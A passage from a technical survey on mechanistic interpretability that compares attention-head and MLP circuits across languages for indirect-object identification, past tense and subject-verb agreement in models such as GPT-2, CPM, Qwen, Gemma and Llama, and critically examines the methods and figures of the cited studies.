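A multilingual model might use the same circuit for two languages because it learned both with one set of weights. To see whether similar circuits develop in models trained separately, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese model. A distilled model is a small model trained to imitate a larger one. The two models have the same architecture. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.5% of prompts, and CPM did so on 84.5%. The right name was the top prediction on 97.5% of prompts for GPT-2 small and 57.5% for CPM.

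The table combines their results with Wang and colleagues' list of S-inhibition heads. The label "9.6" means layer 9, head 6.

| Role | GPT-2 small (English) | Distilled CPM (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.0 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none found |
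| Copy suppression | none found | 11.2 |

The main steps are the same and come in roughly the same order. Zhang and colleagues also checked the S-inhibition step in CPM by ablating head 7.0. Without it, the name movers promoted both names instead of mainly the indirect object.

GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer, while CPM's copy suppression head lowers the logit of the repeated name, which makes the right answer more likely. The CPM head takes its information directly from the duplicate token heads, without the S-inhibition step.

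This does not establish a difference between English and Chinese, because there is only one model for each language, and the two models also differ in training data, accuracy and the use of distillation. Zhang and colleagues' circuits for BLOOM and Qwen, which both handle Chinese, include negative name movers. The categories also overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* describes components that lower confidence in a prediction as part of a general behaviour called copy suppression, which would also describe GPT-2's negative name movers.

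Calling two circuits "the same" is a much weaker claim here than within BLOOM. When two languages use the same head in BLOOM, they use the same weights, and ablating the head can hurt performance in both. GPT-2 small and CPM share no weights. Head 5.5 is an induction head in both models, but the matching number is a coincidence. Heads with the same number in the two models have no special connection, so it makes no sense to compute the overlap between the models' components. We also can't simply copy an activation from one model into the other, because a direction that represents "repeated name" in GPT-2's residual stream may represent something unrelated, or nothing, in CPM's.

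Only the heads' roles can be compared, and these depend on how broadly researchers define them. Both models have heads that detect repeats and heads that copy names, but heads with the same label could work in different ways. Zhang and colleagues also started from roles that Wang and colleagues had defined in GPT-2, so a step unique to Chinese would have been harder to recognise.

The similarity is still interesting, because neither model learned from the other. One explanation is that English and Chinese share a structure that favours this solution. Another is that transformers tend to develop heads for copying and detecting repeats in any language, and that these heads are well suited to the task. Ferrando and Voita found that OPT-125m, another English model of the same shape, uses similar routes to GPT-2 small for IOI, so independently trained models can converge within one language too.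 The comparison with CPM doesn't show how much the languages themselves contribute.

### Shared heads that receive different signals

A model can use the same name mover head for two languages but direct the head's attention differently in each. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences with ACC++, a method that traces the information that makes each head attend where it does.

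A head's score for attending from token $d$ to token $s$, before the scores become attention weights, is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the two tokens' residual streams and $\Omega$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The sum on the right splits the matrix into separate channels. Channel $k$ has a strength $\sigma_k$, a direction $u_k$ that the head reads at the token it attends from, and a direction $v_k$ that it reads at the token it attends to. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions.

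For example, suppose a name mover has two channels, with strengths 2 and 1. Along the directions the head reads, the stream has values of 3 and 1 at "to" and 2 and 0 at "Mary". The score is 2 × 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 12. If an earlier head contributed 2 of the 3 in the first value at "to", removing that signal lowers the score to 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

ACC++ lists every such signal, ranks them with integrated gradients, and removes them from the top until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts this process at the components that affect the answer directly, then repeats it for the heads that sent the removed signals. It needs a single forward pass and no corrupted prompt, so it produces a separate circuit for every prompt.

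Franco and colleagues represent each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their channels. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus the intersection over union of these sets. Suppose the English and French circuits each have a single edge, from head A to head B, but it uses channel 3 in English and channel 7 in French. The two circuits have the same components, but the distance between them is 1, the maximum.

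Signals can differ a lot even within English. Franco and colleagues traced GPT-2 small on IOI prompts with the indirect object either first ("Mary and John ... John gave") or second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). The circuits formed two clean groups by name order. Name mover 9.9 appeared in both groups, but the signals that set its query pointed in partly opposite directions (negative cosine similarity).

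When the indirect object came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, wrote a matching signal at the last token, and head 9.9 attended to the marked name. When the indirect object came first, this couldn't work, and the circuit relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model generated these descriptions from text where each signal was strong, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The finding that the signals differ doesn't depend on the descriptions.

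Name order can also affect the circuits that researchers find by patching. In one test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit traced on prompts with the indirect object first had a faithfulness of 0.87 on those prompts and 0.54 on the opposite order. The circuit traced on the opposite order did well on both, at 0.93 and 0.94. In another test, the circuit traced on indirect-object-first prompts dropped only from 0.96 to 0.86. Researchers comparing languages could easily mistake an effect of name order for an effect of language if their two sets of prompts mixed the orders in different proportions.

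To control for this, Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with the same four sentence templates and both name orders in every language. In mGPT, a multilingual model, most of the same heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding. However, the signals were only partly the same. The circuits split first by name order and then by language, so an English and a French prompt with the same name order could have more similar circuits than two English prompts with different orders.

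Gemma-2 2B also used mostly the same components in every language, but its circuits grouped by language, not by name order. Name order had no clean effect in English either. In both models, then, the signals vary with language, but the larger effect of name order appears only in mGPT.

The results don't show what the language-specific signals represent. Changing the language also changes the words, and in Pythia-160M, an English model, different wordings of the same task alone produced separate groups. Some of the differences may therefore come from particular words rather than from a general signal for French or Spanish. For example, the Spanish prompts include "le" before the verb, which indicates an upcoming indirect object, and the prompts in the other three languages have no equivalent. ACC++ also traces only what makes a head attend to a token, not what the head then copies, so a name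 mover could respond to different signals in two languages and still produce the same kind of output.

Franco and colleagues report that related languages have more similar circuits. In mGPT, the distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with their syntactic distance and at 0.88 with their distance in the family tree. The figures for Gemma-2 2B were 0.80 and 0.84. But these correlations rest on only six pairs of languages, and three of the four languages are Romance. A model that treated English differently from the other three could produce a high correlation, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. They did not test Chinese, so it remains unknown whether the heads that BLOOM uses for both English and Chinese receive the same signals in each.

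## The past tense, which English marks on the verb and Chinese does not

The indirect-object task requires almost the same thing of a model in English and Chinese, so it isn't surprising that the two languages share most of the circuit. For their second task, Zhang and colleagues chose the past tense, which changes an English verb but not a Chinese one. Chinese uses other words, such as "yesterday", to show when something happened. If a multilingual model has components that it needs only for English, this task might reveal them.

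### The same sentences in both languages

The prompts look like this:

- Now I visit. Yesterday I also
- 现在我参观。昨天我也

The Chinese template matches the English one word for word. The right continuations are "visited" and 参观, so the model has to find the verb and change its form in English, but only has to repeat it in Chinese. A second template reverses the order ("Yesterday I visited. Now I also"), which changes the right continuation to "visit" in English but leaves it as 参观 in Chinese.

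Zhang and colleagues took English verbs from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, and kept only those with a regular past tense. Native speakers checked the Chinese translations. The final set has 62 verbs, each a single token in both languages.

The experiments on this task used Qwen2-0.5B-instruct because BLOOM's top prediction was the right Chinese verb on only 12.9% of prompts. Qwen's top prediction was right for 16 of the 62 Chinese verbs (25.81%). In English, Qwen ranked the past form above the present form for 60 verbs (96.77%), and the past form was its top prediction for 36 (58.06%). The ranking of past against present has no Chinese equivalent because the Chinese verb has no second form to compare.

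Qwen's top choice was the repeated verb in 16 of the 62 Chinese prompts, so an average over all of them mostly describes cases where it ranked another word first. This score doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen is bad at copying Chinese verbs, because the prompt includes no instruction to repeat the verb and many other words could follow "Yesterday I also".

### Copy heads and past-tense heads

Information flow routes showed that many heads in the early layers were often active in both languages. The later layers had far fewer shared heads, and on Chinese prompts almost no head in layers 19 and 20 was often active. (Qwen2-0.5B has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.)

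In path patching with the two English templates, heads 19.4 and 19.5 had the largest effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues call them past-tense heads. The heads' outputs promote "was", "were" and the past forms of verbs that don't appear in the prompt. Even on Chinese prompts, they also promote Chinese verbs followed by 了, a particle that marks a completed action. Head 19.4 was often active in English and rarely in Chinese. It therefore seems to write something related to the past in both languages but to contribute much less in Chinese.

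Patching between tenses is a poor way to find the heads that select the verb itself, because both prompts contain the same verb. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how strongly each head's output promotes verbs, and found three copy heads: 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13. Despite their name, these heads promote several forms of the verb, along with words of similar spelling or related meaning, including antonyms. Some other part of the model therefore has to pick the right form.

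Zhang and colleagues then set each group of heads to zero and recorded how far verbs moved in the model's ranking of possible next tokens:

| Heads removed | Past-tense verbs (English) | Present-tense verbs (English) | Chinese verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy heads | down 142 places | down 221 | down 202 |
| Past-tense heads | correct verb almost unchanged | up 83 | correct verb up 5 |

The copy heads matter in both languages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that past-tense verbs fell less than present-tense ones because the past-tense heads were still suppressing the present tense.

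They also describe the past-tense heads as crucial for the English task, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Removing these heads made the present form the second most likely token, but the correct past form kept roughly the same rank. Patching could still give the heads a high score, because it measures the difference between the two forms' logits. Suppose "visited" has a logit of 12 and "visit" has 8, and removing the heads raises "visit" to 11. The difference falls from 4 to 1, but "visited" still has the higher logit. The heads help to separate the two tenses, but the model doesn't appear to need them to produce the past form. Other heads might also compensate for their loss, as the backup heads do in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit.

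In Chinese, removing the past-tense heads slightly improved the rank of the correct verb. One possible reason is that these heads promote verbs with 了, which compete with the bare verb that the task counts as correct.

Average changes in rank are hard to interpret. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, and a fall of 142 places matters a lot for a word ranked first but not for one ranked 5,000th. Zhang and colleagues also don't report what happens when they remove random heads from the same layers, so some of the damage could come from zero-ablation itself.

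### The late MLP layers

The idea that late MLP layers put verbs into the past tense comes from earlier work on English. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave models prompts such as "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". After every layer, they converted the residual stream at the last token into a prediction, as though that layer were the final one. In the middle layers, the word from the prompt ("abolish") tended to become the top prediction. The answer ("abolished") then replaced it, typically when an MLP layer added its output.

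To test whether this output works for any verb, they saved it from a single prompt in GPT-2 Medium. They then ran the model on repeating nonsense sequences that contained another verb, and replaced the outputs of the last six MLP layers with the saved vector. The past form of the new verb rose in the model's ranked predictions from about 7th to 3rd for regular verbs, and from about 6th to 3rd for irregular ones. It became the top prediction only 7.8% of the time, so the vector makes the past tense more likely but usually isn't enough alone to produce it.

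Zhang and colleagues removed the MLP layers from layer 20 onwards in Qwen:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English: past form ranked above present form | 97.44% | 47.44% |
| English: right verb is the top prediction | 58.06% | 17.74% |
| Chinese: right verb is the top prediction | 25.08% | 24.19% |

An accuracy of 47% is about what random guessing between the two forms would give. In the example shown, "visited" dropped one place, while "visit", "visits" and two Chinese words for "visit" moved to the top. These are the kinds of words that the copy heads promote. Without the late MLP layers, the model still has the right verb but often not the right form. The Chinese words suggest that these layers may also help keep the answer in English, though this is only one example.

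The baselines differ slightly from those given elsewhere in the paper. English accuracy is 96.77% in one passage and 97.44% in another, and the Chinese figure appears as 25.81%, 25.9% and 25.08%. No whole number of correct answers out of 62 verbs gives 97.44%, 47.44% or 25.08%. The first two would fit 76 and 37 correct answers out of 78, so they may come from a different set of verbs. The text also gives the removed layers as 20–24, while the figure caption gives 20–23, which must be right because the model's last layer is 23.

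The main result still holds. The number of verbs that Qwen predicted correctly fell from 36 to 11 in English, but only from 16 to 15 in Chinese. The low Chinese baseline doesn't explain this difference, because if the late MLP layers mattered as much in Chinese as in English, the Chinese number would have fallen to about five. However, the result depends on a small number of verbs that Qwen already copied successfully, which may be the easiest ones.

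### English, or any answer that isn't in the prompt?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses language-specific components where a language requires them. But the English and Chinese prompts also differ in that only the Chinese prompts already contain the answer.

Merullo and colleagues had tested this difference within English. They gave models one worked example, then asked for the colour of an object in a list. If the example's answer was "silver", the model could copy "brown" from the list. If it was "Silver", the model had to produce "Brown", which didn't appear in the prompt. They then removed MLP layers from the top of the model downwards. With 24 MLP layers removed, the largest BLOOM model lost 17% of its accuracy when it could copy the answer. When it had to capitalise the word, it lost 73%, leaving its accuracy at 1%.

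This matches the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, but within a single language. Their late MLP layers may therefore be needed whenever the answer is absent from the prompt, rather than specifically for English. English prompts that only require copying would help separate the two explanations. For example, the model can copy "visited" to continue "Yesterday I visited. Last week I also". Verbs such as "cut", whose past and present forms are identical, would also work, but Zhang and colleagues excluded irregular verbs. If removing the late MLP layers did little damage on such prompts, the layers would be specific to changing the word rather than to English.

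It would also help to test a language such as Spanish, which marks the past tense on the verb with different endings from English. If the same neurons in those layers handled both English and Spanish, they would be shared components that the Chinese task does not need, and it would be misleading to call them English components.

The path patching has a similar gap, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only in English. Chinese has no minimal pair for tense, but a researcher could change the verb instead. A Chinese prompt with 参观 and another with the word for "walk" have different right answers, and so do their English versions. Patching between the two prompts in each language would trace how the model copies the verb. A researcher could also use the second measure that Gidi and colleagues used for verbs that never change form, which needs no wrong answer for comparison.

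### One task with an added step, or two tasks

The two sets of prompts mean the same thing, and a bilingual speaker would probably call them the same task. On this view, Qwen performs one task with a partly shared circuit, with an extra step at the end for English.

Hanna and colleagues define a task more narrowly, as a set of minimal pairs and a measure of performance. Under that definition, the Chinese prompts pose a copying task rather than a past-tense task, and the model could solve them without using the information that the sentence is about yesterday. The shared copy heads then show only that Qwen copies verbs with the same heads in both languages, which is interesting but is little evidence of how the model handles tense in Chinese.

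The second description fits the experiments better. The English task seems to contain the Chinese one. If so, the English circuit should work on the Chinese prompts, but the Chinese circuit should fail on the English ones. The experiments did not test this. A fairer comparison of tense would also need Chinese prompts in which time affects the answer. Prompts that call for 了 might work, although 了 marks completion rather than past tense.

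A circuit can gain components without a change of language. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) lists 12 attention heads for its basic English task and 55 for the past-tense version, including the original 12. If the basic task had been in Chinese, the other 43 heads could easily have been mistaken for English-specific ones.

### Tense in eight languages

*TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) studied tense in Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, using English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Thai. It didn't include Chinese, but Thai verbs don't change with tense either. Thai uses separate words such as jà ("will") and láew ("already").

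The researchers took simple sentences from annotated collections of text and used software to put each one into the past, present and future. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tense from the model's internal state at the main verb. The probes could do this from the early layers onwards, even in sentences without words such as "yesterday".

A probe trained on one language often worked on related ones, especially among the Romance languages. Probes generally transferred poorly to Hindi and Thai, though those trained on English or German did moderately well. When the researchers trained on seven languages and tested on the eighth, the past tense transferred best. For Thai, it transferred best in the middle layers, while the present and future stayed near chance. A model can therefore represent the past in partly similar ways in languages that inflect their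 verbs and in one that doesn't. This is consistent with the Qwen heads that promote 了 on Chinese prompts, but probing can't establish that the model uses the information detected.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages and found signals for grammar that were shared between languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. Some features responded to the past tense in several languages. In Llama, removing the features that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average performance of probes for tense, number and other grammatical categories to 61%, which is near chance.

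Tumurchuluun and colleagues used causal tracing to test what the model uses. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts a run by adding random noise to some of its token vectors. One prompt was "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple" followed by "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she". They added noise to the verbs, then restored the original states at one point in the model at a time. In every language, restoring the attention output around layer 16 recovered much of the correct verb's probability. Restoring MLP states had a smaller effect, strongest near layer 15.

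This need not contradict the importance of late MLP layers in Qwen, because "ate" is already in the Llama prompt and the model can copy it. By Merullo and colleagues' account, the model should rely mostly on attention here. The experiment shows where Llama carries the information needed to repeat a verb in the right tense, but not where it would turn "eat" into "ate". It also doesn't show that the languages share heads or signals, since all the restored states came from the same prompt in the same language. The paper calls the middle layers "functionally necessary" for tense, but restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient.

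Finally, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find tense features in English and multiplied them by a constant, which is known as steering. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with "barks", "barked" and "will bark" as options. The table compares the accuracy of the unsteered model with two settings that multiply the chosen features by 5:

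| Features strengthened | Language | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 81% | 39% | 76% |
| Past, layer 15 | English | 84% | 36% | 85% |
| Present, layers 15 and 16 | English | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| None | German | 63% | 60% | 44% |
| Past, layer 15 | German | 68% | 65% | 42% |
| Present, layers 15 and 16 | German | 53% | 72% | 38% |

The English features also affect German, so the two languages share at least some signals that influence the answer. The experiments on Qwen lack this causal evidence. But strengthening the future-tense features never improved German accuracy on the future tense. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest that German word order may be responsible, since "wird" ("will") and the main verb can be far apart.

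It is less clear that the features represent particular tenses. Strengthening the "past" features in English improved accuracy on the future by nine percentage points and on the past by only three. All four past features at layer 15 were also selected for the future. The present features look more specific, but strengthening them improved accuracy on the present partly by reducing it on the past. The model also answers with a letter, so the test measures whether it chooses the right option, not whether it can inflect a verb. Tumurchuluun and colleagues steered the model only in English and German, which both mark the past on the verb, so the results don't show whether English tense features would have any effect in Thai or Chinese.

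## Subject-verb agreement and the sharing of circuits where grammar is shared

Qwen's past-tense heads contributed little in Chinese, where the verb keeps the same form. Subject-verb agreement allows a comparison between languages that both change the verb to match the subject. English has "she was" and "they were", and Spanish has "era" and "eran". If models reuse a circuit wherever two languages share a piece of grammar, they should reuse one for agreement. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found that models trained to predict the next word use some of the same neurons for agreement in different languages. Later studies examined what signal the shared components carry and which languages share them.

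### A number signal in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced agreement in Gemma 2B, a Google model with 18 layers. Their minimal pairs look like this, with the word to predict at the end:

| Language | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| English | The executive that embarrassed the manager has | The executives that embarrassed the manager have |
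| Spanish | El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante era | Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante eran |

The Spanish sentence begins, in translation, "The engineer who helped the singer was". In English, only the subject noun differs between the singular and plural prompts, but in Spanish the article and the verb "helped" change too, so the model has three clues to the number instead of one.

Patching gave nearly the same results in both languages. Information about the subject reaches the last token at layer 13, and the MLP layers from that layer on use it to determine the verb form. At the last token, head 13.7 (layer 13, head 7) and head 17.4 push towards the right form, while head 17.7 pushes against it. In English, head 13.7 had the largest effect.

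One neuron, number 2069, accounts for most of what the layer-13 MLP contributes. In Gemma, a neuron's value is the product of two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$g(x\cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x\cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

The function $g$ is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so the first factor acts roughly as a switch. The second factor can be positive or negative, so one neuron can have two opposite effects. Neuron 2069 promotes "are" and "were" when it is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied head 13.7's output by the neuron's input weights, $w_{\text{in}}$, and got negative values for singular subjects and positive values for plural ones. The head therefore seems to write a signal for the subject's number, which the neuron reads.

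### Flipping Spanish verbs with an English direction

To test whether English and Spanish use the same signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took a direction from English prompts and applied it to Spanish ones:

1. They ran English prompts and recorded head 13.7's output at the last token.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. This direction, called the first principal component or PC1, separated singular subjects from plural ones.
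3. They ran Spanish prompts, and added a multiple of the English direction to the head's output when the subject was singular or subtracted it when the subject was plural.

As a formula, the new output is

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{13.7} \pm \alpha\,\mathrm{PC1}_{\text{English}}$$

where PC1 has length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. In the published version, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used 50 English examples and chose $\alpha$ to match the size of the head's normal output.

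Suppose the head's output has two coordinates. The English outputs are (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) for singular subjects, and (2, 1) and (2, −1) for plural ones. They vary most along the first coordinate, so PC1 is (1, 0). On a Spanish prompt with a singular subject, the output is (−1.5, 3). A later neuron with input weights (0.5, 0) receives −0.75 and promotes the singular verb. Adding 3 × PC1 changes the output to (1.5, 3), so the neuron receives 0.75 and promotes the plural verb instead. The second coordinate, which might carry something unrelated, is still 3.

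In Gemma 2B, adding the English direction made the plural verb more likely than the singular after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse after plural subjects. Most other predictions stayed the same. In one example, the singular verbs "era", "es" and "fue" dropped out of the ten most likely next tokens and the plural verbs "son" and "eran" entered, while common words such as "de" and "en" remained. The most likely token wasn't a verb before or after the change, so the intervention affected which verb form was more likely but not necessarily what the model would write next.

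This result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between two lists of heads. If head 13.7 encoded number differently in each language, the English direction should have had little effect on Spanish verbs. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses the same signal in both languages, as well as the same head. It did not include a comparison with random directions of the same size, but an arbitrary vector would be unlikely to change mainly the number of the verb.

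English and Spanish share only some of the components that read the signal. The last MLP layer contributes much more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons, number 1138, activates only for plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, French and Portuguese. This neuron also reads the output of head 13.7, so the shared signal reaches both general and language-specific neurons. Negative values of neuron 2069 promote English singulars, but also some plural forms in other languages, such as the Spanish "continúan" ("they continue"). Other neurons presumably correct for this.

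Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a similar head. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction greatly reduced the model's preference for the right Spanish verb, but completely reversed it only for plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution against assuming that the same signal works in all models and languages, because all three models come from one family and English and Spanish are fairly similar.

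### Twenty-nine languages and two measures of recovery

Gidi and colleagues studied whether models share more of the agreement circuit between languages that inflect their verbs. They used six models from five families: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. In 24 of their 29 languages, present-tense verbs change to agree with the subject. Verbs do not change this way in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English they do so only in the third-person singular.

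The English prompt was "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which should be followed by "speaks". The researchers translated this template into the other languages and compared four pairs of subjects: "I" with "you", "I" with "he", "he" with "they", and "we" with "they". For each pair, they took 50 prompts and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run. They did this in both directions, so each subject served as the clean one. This produced an importance score for every head.

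They scored the patches in two ways. Target-logit recovery measures how much the patch raises the logit of the right form:

$$M_{\text{target}}(\ell,h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[L_{\text{patch}}^{(\ell,h,i)}\right]_{y_i}-\left[L_{\text{corr}}^{(i)}\right]_{y_i}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{corr}}^{(i)}$ contains the logits of the corrupted run on prompt $i$, $L_{\text{patch}}^{(\ell,h,i)}$ contains the logits after patching head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $y_i$ is the last token of the correct form for the clean prompt.

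Minimal-pair recovery compares the two forms. If $D$ is the logit of the clean form minus the logit of the corrupted form, averaged over prompts, then

$$M_{\text{pair}}(\ell,h)=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}(\ell,h)-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In practice, they also add a tiny number to the denominator so that it can't be zero. An invented example with the Spanish verb "hablar" ("to speak") shows how the measures can disagree. The clean subject is "él" ("he") and the corrupted one is "yo" ("I"):

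| Run | Logit of "habla" | Logit of "hablo" | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 8 | | |
| Corrupted | 7 | 11 | | |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 9 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

Both heads raise the logit of "habla" by 2, but head B raises the logit of "hablo" just as much. Head B therefore doesn't help the model choose between the two forms, and only minimal-pair recovery detects this.

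Minimal-pair recovery doesn't work for Swedish because the verb has the same form with both subjects, as in "jag talar" ("I speak") and "han talar" ("he speaks"). The clean and corrupted forms are the same token, so every $D$ is that token's logit minus itself, and every head scores zero. Target-logit recovery still gives a score, but it instead measures whether information about "han" makes "talar" more likely than information about "jag" does, even though "talar" is correct after both.

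### Similarity among languages that inflect

Gidi and colleagues then correlated the heads' scores between pairs of languages within the same model. The table gives the average correlations among the languages that inflect, using minimal-pair recovery:

| Pair of subjects | First subject clean | Second subject clean |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and "you" | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| "I" and "he" | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| "he" and "they" | 0.56 | 0.54 |
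| "we" and "they" | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The overall average correlation is 0.59, and it doesn't depend on a single contrast or a small group of related languages. But the standard deviation is 0.32, so some comparisons are far from the average. When Gidi and colleagues used target-logit recovery for the same languages, the correlations were lower and more variable. The head scores therefore match best when the measure isolates the choice between the two verb forms.

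A few influential heads could account for much of the 0.59 correlation. A model of this size has hundreds of heads, most of which probably have almost no effect on agreement, and a Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few large scores. If a head like Gemma 2B's 13.7 dominates in two languages, the correlation can be high even when the smaller contributors differ. Gidi and colleagues' checks are consistent with this. Cosine similarity gave much the same result as Pearson correlation, whether they used all heads or only the top-ranked ones, but Spearman correlation was much noisier. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the scores, so the many unimportant heads have more influence on it.

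Residual-stream coordinates provide similar evidence. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of coordinates that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of the coordinates for subject-verb agreement. But in English, these coordinates also overlapped with those for other kinds of agreement, such as "this dog" and "these dogs". Each kind shared 15 to 23% of its coordinates with the others, compared with 6 to 8% for unrelated grammar. The coordinates that languages share may therefore be used for agreement in general, not just subject-verb agreement.

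### Languages that don't inflect, and English in between

Gidi and colleagues had to use target-logit recovery to include all 29 languages. In every model family, scores were clearly more similar between two inflecting languages than between an inflecting and a non-inflecting language. Similarity among the four non-inflecting languages was also relatively low. The researchers conclude that a model reuses circuitry when two languages require the same grammatical operation.

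Another explanation is that the scores for non-inflecting languages are mostly noise. If the pronoun doesn't change the right answer, patching it has little to restore, and small, erratic scores won't correlate well with anything. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish make up three of the six pairs of non-inflecting languages, and they are so closely related that it would be surprising if models used unrelated heads for them. Correlating the scores from two batches of Swedish prompts would show how consistent those scores are, but Gidi and colleagues don't report such a check.

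Unequal reliability caused this problem in a similar study, *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026). Rahbar trained a classifier in each of 17 languages to distinguish correct from incorrect agreement, using the internal states of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model. The classifiers worked less well on languages with more distant syntax (the correlation between accuracy and distance was −0.66). But the classifiers for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five languages most distant from the rest, did no better than chance even on their own languages. Without these four, the correlation was −0.47. Dropping them also narrowed the range of distances, which by itself weakens a correlation, so Rahbar could not separate the effect of distance from the effect of bad classifiers.

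Gidi and colleagues get a better comparison within English, whose verb changes between "I" and "he" and between "he" and "they", but not between "I" and "you" or between "we" and "they". In all six models, English was more similar to the inflecting languages on the contrasts where its verb changes than on the others. The difference was largest in Gemma and BLOOM and small in Mistral and Llama 2. Neither the amount of English training data nor anything else about English as a whole can explain this difference.

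The contrasts themselves differ, but the earlier table suggests that the third-person ones are not simply more alike in every language. Among inflecting languages, the average correlation is 0.586 both for the two contrasts that change the English verb and for the two that don't. This check is approximate because the table uses minimal-pair recovery, while the English comparison uses target-logit recovery.

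It is unclear what happens inside the model when the verb doesn't change with its subject. The model might not compute the subject's person and number, or it might carry them to the last token without affecting the verb. Swedish adjectives change with number, so tracking number would be useful to a model that handles Swedish. Target-logit recovery measures only the verb's logit, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would check whether a number direction found in another language separates singular from plural subjects in Swedish.

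### What the shared heads attend to

The 20 highest-scoring heads in each condition divided their attention from the last token as follows. The share for the infinitive is whatever the other two leave:

| Measure and languages | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair, inflecting | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |
| Target-logit, inflecting | 29.1% | 2.4% | 68.5% |
| Target-logit, non-inflecting | 17.7% | 6.1% | 76.2% |

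In inflecting languages, the important heads attend more to the pronoun, which determines the verb form, and less to the infinitive than they do in other languages. The greater attention to the infinitive there would make sense if the model mostly copies the verb from the prompt, as Qwen does with the Chinese past-tense prompts, but the infinitive's share of attention is small in both groups.

For heads in the top 20 of two inflecting languages, these attention shares had an average similarity of about 0.93 between the languages, which Gidi and colleagues take as evidence that such heads play similar roles in both. But the comparison uses only three categories, and most attention goes to "everything else". Even the average profiles in the last two rows of the table, which they describe as a stark contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.97. Individual heads vary more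 than averages do, so 0.93 may still be evidence of similar roles, but to judge that we would need to know how similar two different heads are within one language.

### How far the correlations go

In further tests on 16 languages, Gidi and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy in a language reliably predicted how similar the head scores were. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had no consistent effect either. In a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, similarity tended to rise between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps. This suggests that shared circuitry develops during training, although the scores may also become less noisy as the model gets better at the task.

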